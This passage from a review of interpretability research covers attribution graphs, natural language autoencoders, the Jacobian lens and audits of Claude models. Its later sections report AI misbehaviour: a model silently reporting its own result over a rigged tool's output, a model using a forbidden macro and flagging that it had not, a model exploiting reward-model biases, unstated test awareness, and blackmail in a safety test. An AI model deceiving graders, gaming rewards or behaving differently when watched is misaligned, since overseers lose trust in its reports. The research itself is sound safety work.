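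An "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, without any planning. To check, the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The boost then had a much weaker effect on "an", so the effect depends largely on intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is hard to rule out for this task, but it is much less plausible for "is 1", where the models also showed signs of planning.

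Longer plans were mostly absent. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme, but its graphs suggest that it deals with the rhyme only towards the end of the second line. There, features for "near the end of a line" make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The largest model ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They next removed the last word and had the model supply it again, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered run or the original run, so the words before the rhyme had done little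 to prepare for it.

Haiku, by contrast, restructured its line to end in "rabbit" or "green". This may be because Haiku is more capable, but the experiments also differed. The Haiku study changed features for particular words, whereas this one changed features for sounds. Many words share a sound, so a line needs less preparation to end in one of them. In simple stories, when Hanna and Ameisen steered with features for particular words, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night". But only a few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

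These results don't show how far today's much larger production models plan ahead, but planning increased with model size, which is a reason to test them. Reinforcement learning may also strengthen planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs and has to continue from its mistake, so it has more to gain from planning.

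### What reasoning training changes

Graphs of a reasoning model mix what it learned from reasoning training with what it could already do. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, separated the two. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its larger reasoning model R1. At each layer, an adapter T learns only the difference between the old and new MLP layers:

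MLP_old(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_new(x)

Attention and all other parts come from the reasoning model. The adapters have 8,192 features per layer, but only 0.1 to 10 are active on an average token. A transcoder that imitates a whole layer typically needs 20 to 200 active features.

Without an adapter, this combined model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. On maths and science tests, the combined model wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. The adapters capture much of what the training changed, but their task is easier than a full transcoder's because most of the original network is still in place.

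A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 adapter features into types. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned maths, science or code, and only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning. Hu and colleagues tentatively conclude that reasoning training may have added more subject knowledge than new ways of reasoning. These counts are weak evidence for this, because a few features can have a large effect, as their own study of the word "Wait" shows.

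Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then check or revise their work. In one case, the model had just found the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". In the attribution graph, most of the support for "Wait" came from features that promote words like "wait" and "hmm". These features got some of their input from features active only on the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, and the rest directly from the text through the old model's layers. The researchers found no adapter features for checking the answer or for uncertainty, and no meaningful contribution from the "70".

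They then selected 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to formatting, and tested both groups over whole answers:

| Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Both groups removed | 0.5 |
| Only formatting features added to the old MLP layers | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation features added | 1.5 |
| Both groups added | 8.2 |

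Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably makes the word rarer. The last three rows are more informative because removing both groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as the graph had suggested. Removing both also shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy did not change on three of the four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems.

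In this model, then, "Wait" is often closer to a habit than to a report of doubt, so it may not be evidence that the model has noticed a problem. However, the graph only passes signals through the old model's layers, so it would not show a feature for doubt there. A check for problems in those layers should still have appeared as a contribution from the "70", unless it worked by changing where the model attends. The model had also learned to reason by copying another model's transcripts, which might have taught it to write "Wait" without the reason for it. A model that developed the habit through its own reinforcement learning could be different.

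### From graphs to words

A classifier can use unlabelled features, but a person needs labels to learn what step a model took. Even careful researchers can mislabel a feature, as happened with the 6 + 9 feature in the addition study.

An accurate label can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that a model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. This is feature splitting, where a dictionary divides what people would treat as one concept into many features for different contexts. A feature labelled "say during" on one prompt may play no part in producing the word on another. For the same reason, a search across many prompts for a single "intends to deceive" feature could miss most of the cases.

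Labelling is also slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has a language model write extra prompts related to the original one, then groups features by how active they are on these prompts. This can separate a feature that is active on every mention of Texas from one that responds only to Dallas.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by function. For each neuron, it computes how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Labels are usually based on the text immediately around where a unit is active, but beyond the first three layers, the preceding eight tokens often weren't enough to explain a neuron's activity.

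If a is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and b that of their effects, the similarity used for grouping is their harmonic mean:

2ab / (a + b)

The method first sets negative similarities to zero. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0 score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.45. This scoring separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's inputs and effects from the description alone.

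Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They had GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They tested whether another language model could use a group's description to pick out its members.

| Method | What the description has to predict | Human work | Automatic | Chance |
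|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Which tokens drive the group (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0 |
| ADAG | Which outputs the group promotes (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Patel and colleagues | The one group member among ten features | 67% | 81% | 10% |
| Patel and colleagues | The five matching texts among ten | 82% | 82% | 50% |

The ADAG rows compare descriptions of the same eight human-selected groups, while the other two rows compare groupings of 15 graphs. ADAG also keeps the best of 20 machine-written descriptions, which may explain part of its lead. Patel and colleagues did not run probe prompting on their graphs, so that method has no comparable score here.

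The scores measure whether a group is coherent, which doesn't guarantee that it explains anything. Patel and colleagues showed this with about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 group labels named any arithmetic mechanism. Most labels were names like "digit 4" or "plus sign", and no label in the two graphs they show describes a carrying, lookup or size-estimating step. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the labels scored 87% on picking out the group member. A "digit 4" group is easy to recognise because it consists of features for the digit 4.

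The same pipeline did much better with capitals. Patel and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and the pipeline found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt when it labels the groups, so it might have labelled a vague group "Texas" just because Dallas is in Texas. This is less of a concern because setting the groups to zero generally made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely. So in this model the intermediate step is nearly always present on this kind of question and usually affects the answer.

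This result is easier to interpret than the original Dallas swap because the researchers didn't have to push features below zero or insert another state. But it covers only one type of question, with a known intermediate step. When they applied the pipeline to 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, a language model selected 10 graphs for them to read, and they found two interesting. In one, the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest this was planning, but they report no intervention to test it.

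ADAG has also been used to explain a behaviour that people had not already worked out by hand. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes tells a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. ADAG sorted the relevant neurons into 20 groups using about 150 variants of the prompt. Without intervention, 28% of answers gave harmful advice. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers were then incoherent. Doubling the activity of another group raised it to 90%. That group responds to "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, a word few people reading the prompt would have suspected.

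In the same study, the label "urgent medication reminders" is misleading. Arora and colleagues think the group it names mostly helps the model follow instructions in general, although it looks like the source of the harmful advice because switching it off stopped that advice completely.

### Whether transcoders are needed

ADAG works on a model's own neurons, without a transcoder. This seems at odds with the finding by Ameisen and colleagues that CLTs did much better than thresholded neurons. The method comes from an earlier study of verb agreement by Arora and colleagues, who made two changes to the usual way of building neuron circuits.

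They first used the neurons' activities, σ(W_in · x), as units. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the entries of the output vector, W_out · σ(W_in · x). The nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to have distinct roles, but W_out then mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' activities were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output entries.

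The other change was a better estimate of how much each neuron matters. For a pair of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", the score of a neuron is

(v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

where v and v′ are its activities on the two prompts and m is the difference between the logits for "are" and "is". As in a local replacement model, the derivative treats attention patterns and rescaling numbers as constants. It also freezes part of each neuron's nonlinear function. Where two quantities multiply, the method halves the derivative. For 3 × 4 = 12, value times derivative gives 12 for each factor, or 24 in total, whereas halving gives 6 + 6 = 12. The usual alternative averages derivatives over several points between the two prompts, and in this study it took ten backward passes instead of one and gave larger circuits.

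The two studies measured different things, so neither refutes the other. Thresholding keeps very active neurons, whether or not they affect the answer. Arora and colleagues keep the neurons with the largest estimated effect and set the others to their average activity instead of zero. Their circuit therefore only has to carry the difference between singular and plural, while the rest of the network can still supply what the prompts have in common.

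The capitals task can be compared more directly with the Haiku study. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. ADAG later recovered a similar circuit automatically. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that promotes the first word of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" instead.

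This circuit is made of neurons, which are part of the original model, so it can't be an artifact of a transcoder. Evidence from three models and three kinds of unit now supports the same two steps, which makes it unlikely that the Texas step in Haiku is an artifact of the CLT. "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so other neurons can support it. But that group mixes the city with the state, so the drop doesn't measure how much the answer depends on Texas alone.

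Neurons are harder to describe in words, however. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on neurons for the same 100 capitals prompts, it placed only 22% of them in a group, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. This may be partly because the researchers designed the pipeline for transcoder features, but it fits the earlier evidence that transcoders capture specific concepts better.

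Researchers can therefore find an unstated step, and test whether it matters, without a CLT. The CLT's remaining advantages are shorter graphs and features that are easier to name, though the graphs may be shorter because they skip steps. No study has yet compared CLTs, PLTs and neurons on the same model and prompts with the newer way of scoring neurons. Until one does, a neuron circuit is an easy way to check any important step in a transcoder graph, because it requires no further training.

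## Newer readout methods and audits of production models

In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that read hidden content without tracing a circuit. Both start from a single activation, the residual stream vector at one layer and token position. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), published in May, turn this vector into a few short paragraphs. The Jacobian lens, published in July, turns it into a ranked list of words. Neither shows which earlier step produced the content, but the output is much easier to read than a graph. Anthropic gave this readability as a reason for developing NLAs, since trained researchers have to interpret the output of its earlier tools.

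### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model they were studying. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and has to produce a vector close to h. Training minimises the average of

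|h − AR(z)|²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. An explanation that leaves out something important about h leads to a worse reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through sampled words, and its reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction. The finished NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

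This objective doesn't reward true or even readable sentences. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The explanations begin as one model's guesses about another, based only on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

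The two copies could also have learned a code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

The larger problem is that the explanations confabulate. They make many false statements about the text the model has just read, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The explanations are right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are right more often than those that don't. Deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify any single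 claim.

A reader can check these statements against the prompt, but can't do the same for statements about what the model believes or intends, which interest auditors most.

Interventions provide some evidence for these explanations. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, and the explanation at the newline mentioned rabbits. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

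A second experiment is more convincing, because a vector built from text about mice might promote the word "mouse" in any context. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

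### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

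Attribution graphs also use Jacobians, but for one prompt at a time and with attention patterns and MLP outputs held fixed. The lens allows both to change with the activation, then averages over prompts to remove effects specific to one context. If "spider" ranks near the top, the activation tends to make the model say "spider" at some point in many contexts, even if the model never says it in this one.

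The main test uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can answer "8". The word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In a made-up example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the second step as using whatever animal the researchers put there.

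This swap resembles the Texas–California one in the Dallas study but needs no transcoder. Across 50 two-step questions, the new swap made the corresponding new answer the most likely one 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "ant" vector might contain some of the answer "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests the model still had to look up the number of legs after the intermediate step was swapped.

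In another test, they told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words in the lens changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers to "nine" and then "seven" in higher ones. The model output only the copied sentence.

This is silent computation, but it isn't unverbalised reasoning in the sense used so far, because the seven did not affect what the model wrote. We therefore can't check the result by swapping the seven for another number and looking for a change in the output. Such swaps also work worst on numbers. In a test of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping the country changed the answer as expected in 42 of 48 cases, while swapping the number never did. The model may calculate with small numbers in a form that the lens only partly captures.

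A word can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens can also miss information the model uses. The model broke lines at about the right width, which requires tracking the line's length, even when no numbers appeared in the lens.

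Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps seem to replace some of the silent ones, which is an assumption behind the argument for monitoring chains of thought.

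### Unstated evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may lead the model to behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers mostly detect it when a model writes that a situation looks like a test. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, NLAs showed signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not written down.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the NLA explanations described the situation as a constructed scenario meant to manipulate the model.

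To measure how common this was, they used 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and counted a response as aware if a language model judged that at least one of its explanations referred to a test.

By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its text. Written mentions exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports an awareness rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

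The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with 50 ordinary coding sessions. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate for ordinary sessions could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%, so evaluations just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If flagged tokens occurred independently, a rate of about one in 170 would be enough to flag 26% of responses.

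The method also missed awareness on the blackmail test, the one case where the model often stated it. NLAs flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model stated its awareness in writing. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the explanations for tokens next to a written mention showed no awareness.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers made three changes that should affect this belief:

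- They compared evaluations with real use, where the measured awareness was lower.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

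These results show that the measurement responds to the right things, but the verbaliser could also be adding its own inferences. Because it is a language model that can recognise benchmark questions, it might write "benchmark" when an activation contains information about an exam-style chemistry question, even if the original model never made that connection. Rewriting the question as a message from a chemist in a lab would then lower the score without changing the original model's beliefs. Steering does not rule this out either, because it adds the information that the NLA then reports.

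The Jacobian lens is a useful second check because it is a fixed linear map at each layer, so it has less capacity to add inferences. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly they favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. A position that the NLA method had flagged as showing awareness scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The score also rose and fell with steering. The more realistic prompts lowered it on all 11 evaluations, and the drop was significant on eight. These results make it less likely that the awareness was an artefact of the verbaliser, although the lens could still be detecting an exam-like style.

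Finding such a representation doesn't show that it changes the model's behaviour. The best evidence that these representations can do so comes from a similar blackmail test of Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that mentioned a test in writing fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. In most responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

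Recognising the test was therefore only part of the reason for Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The result may not apply to unstated awareness, since Sonnet 4.5 usually said it suspected a test. Removing some of the words, such as "fake", could also have affected the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game with the hidden-goal variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

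The effect of the autoencoders depended on what else the agent had:

| Training data the agent could search | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining and later training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No improvement, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

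In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the response. Its explanations described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

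The third row came out as it did because the documents that gave the model its goal were in the pretraining data, where a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. Agents that also had the later training data tended to search the later data first and did worse.

The NLA's own training data contained none of those documents, which makes its success more impressive. However, both of its halves started as copies of the model with the hidden goal, so they had already learned about the biases, and the NLA didn't have to work out an unfamiliar idea from the activations alone. This isn't a flaw in the test, because the same would be true when auditing a production model.

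The choice of layer is a bigger concern, because someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which one to choose. The researchers trained this NLA at a layer just before the middle of the network, where the earlier study of this variant had found a feature for the biases. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

### What the system cards document

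Only a few public records describe audits that used attribution graphs. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it experimented with attribution graphs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features during its alignment assessment. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one case from this audit. The user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

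The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that result. An attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its answer more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output. The model attended to both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

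The NLA explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, which affects how serious the behaviour looks. The graph supports the claim about where the number came from but provides much less evidence about intent.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to an Opus 4.6 transcript of the same kind. The word "hiding" appeared at the tool call, before the tool had returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as hidden from the user. Without that context, the word would look like a sign of planned deception.

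Another audit used a readout without a graph to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one example, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples.

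Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and also set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model had not mentioned in its text.

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model does not always verbalise. It also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model knows, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. This is a stronger claim than saying a model has a circuit for choosing a number, because it depends on what a representation of wrongdoing means to the model.

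### Path, description or word

The tools differ in what they provide and how they tend to fail:

| Tool | What it yields | Main cost | Available check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A path to one output | Training a dictionary, then reading each graph | Suppress a step and observe the answer | Missing steps or misleading labels |
| NLA | A description of one activation | Training two language models, then about 500 tokens per activation | Compare it with the prompt, or edit it and steer | Fluent text that the activation does not support |
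| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | One calculation per model, then a matrix multiplication per layer | Swap or remove a word's vector | Ambiguous words, or concepts with no single-token name |
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen property | Labelled examples | Test it on new examples | Detecting information the model doesn't use |
| Follow-up question | The model's own account | One more response | Compare it with behaviour | An invented, dishonest or newly inferred answer |

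The reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. The Jacobian lens requires no training of this kind, and Gurnee and colleagues got useful results after averaging over as few as ten prompts.

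The lens requires few resources, but its output is ambiguous. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to mean that the situation is staged. In an audit of Opus 4.5, the word appeared while the model read search results that an auditor had fabricated. In an Opus 4.6 transcript, it appeared as the model was about to insert an invented bug into some code. Searching for the word alone would not distinguish a model that had noticed a fabrication from one that was producing it.

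### How independent the agreement is

Several of these tools give consistent evidence of planned rhymes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for the carrot couplet had "rabbit" features at the newline. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the newline with one built from an explanation about a mouse, the same model consistently wrote "mouse". The Jacobian lens found a planned rhyme in a different couplet, where replacing "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word from "coming" to "morning".

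This is good evidence for planning because the tools can fail in different ways. A transcoder can omit steps and a verbaliser can produce false details, while a linear lens doesn't fail in quite the same way as either. But all the tools read activations from the same family of models, and the researchers already knew what to look for. The NLA experiment on Haiku used the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

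A benchmark by Gurnee and colleagues gives less independent evidence that the lens and NLAs agree. Its correct answers came from the NLA study, so it mainly measured whether the lens could reproduce what NLAs had already found. They gave an auditing agent different readouts and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. With the lens, the agent did about as well as with NLAs on four transcripts and worse on two.

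In a more informative disagreement, the NLA explanations linked the distressed user to Russian before the word "vodka", but the lens showed no Russian-related words at those positions. The champagne test rules out "vodka" as the sole cause of the Russian reply, which is consistent with the NLA account but doesn't prove it. The lens may have missed a concept that no single token expresses well, or the verbaliser may have inferred too much.

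Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and several people worked on both methods. *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. Outsiders can run both methods on open models but can't check the results for Claude this way.

### Is tracing worth the cost?

The case against tracing is now stronger. The spider experiment found an unstated step and tested it without a transcoder, a pruned graph or hand-drawn supernodes. If an auditor already knows what to look for, as with unacknowledged hints, a probe takes even fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that probes might also detect evaluation awareness.

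They also accept that asking the model whether a transcript came from an evaluation might work. However, the model might reach that conclusion only when asked, by combining clues it had not previously put together. It may also answer dishonestly, or be wrong without intending to deceive, as Haiku was when it described carrying the one. A follow-up question is easy enough to ask every time, but the answer is evidence about the earlier computation only if something else supports it.

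The reason to use tracing is to find out how a model reached its answer. A list containing 491 and 492 doesn't show which number determined the answer or where that number came from. An NLA can describe in words how the model got there, but nobody can tell which part of the activation led to that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs reveal what an activation encodes at one point, not the algorithm the model runs.

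Sometimes changing the prompt is enough, though. In the cosine problem, an auditor who only needed to know whether the user's suggestion had influenced Haiku's answer could have changed the suggestion and checked whether the answer changed, without using the graph.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to validate them. Validation seems the best use of tracing now. Tracing makes little sense as the first tool for thousands of transcripts, but it justifies a few hours of work when what a developer should fix depends on how the model reached its output. A fair test of whether attribution graphs help would give two groups of auditors the same models and the same amount of time, but give only one group the graphs. The benchmark with 18 claims did not include attribution graphs, so it doesn't answer this question.

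### What a clean audit is worth

Lindsey and colleagues warned in the Haiku study that their method would quite likely miss safety-relevant computation. The value of finding nothing in an audit depends on how likely the audit was to detect an existing problem.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular hidden problem, and the audit would detect it a quarter of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the problem exists is

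(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

The audit has hardly changed the estimate. With a 90% detection rate, the chance would fall to about 1.1%. These numbers are invented. Haiku's graphs gave satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, but that is not a detection rate for dangerous behaviour. Still, a clean audit can't provide much reassurance if nobody knows its detection rate.

Examining more prompts helps less than it would if each were an independent test, because the same gap can affect every prompt. If each had an independent 25% chance of revealing the problem, ten prompts would miss it only about 6% of the time. But a dictionary may have no feature for the relevant concept, or the auditor may have chosen the wrong layer, as with the NLA that never mentioned reward models. The Jacobian lens could also miss misbehaviour that has become automatic, since the model can continue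 a Spanish passage without using the lens's "Spanish" vector.

Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting problems in copies of the model and running the same audit on them. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with the hidden-goal Haiku variant. On ordinary prompts, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in that variant but neither word in a comparison model. The absence of those words from another model's readouts is therefore modest evidence against that kind of hidden goal. It is weaker evidence against a goal that arose without deliberate training, which may not be associated with such easily recognised words.

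A clean result would also lose value if developers trained models to produce harmless-looking readouts. Dubach worries that this would teach a model to satisfy the reader of its activations. The readouts could then look better while the behaviour stayed the same.
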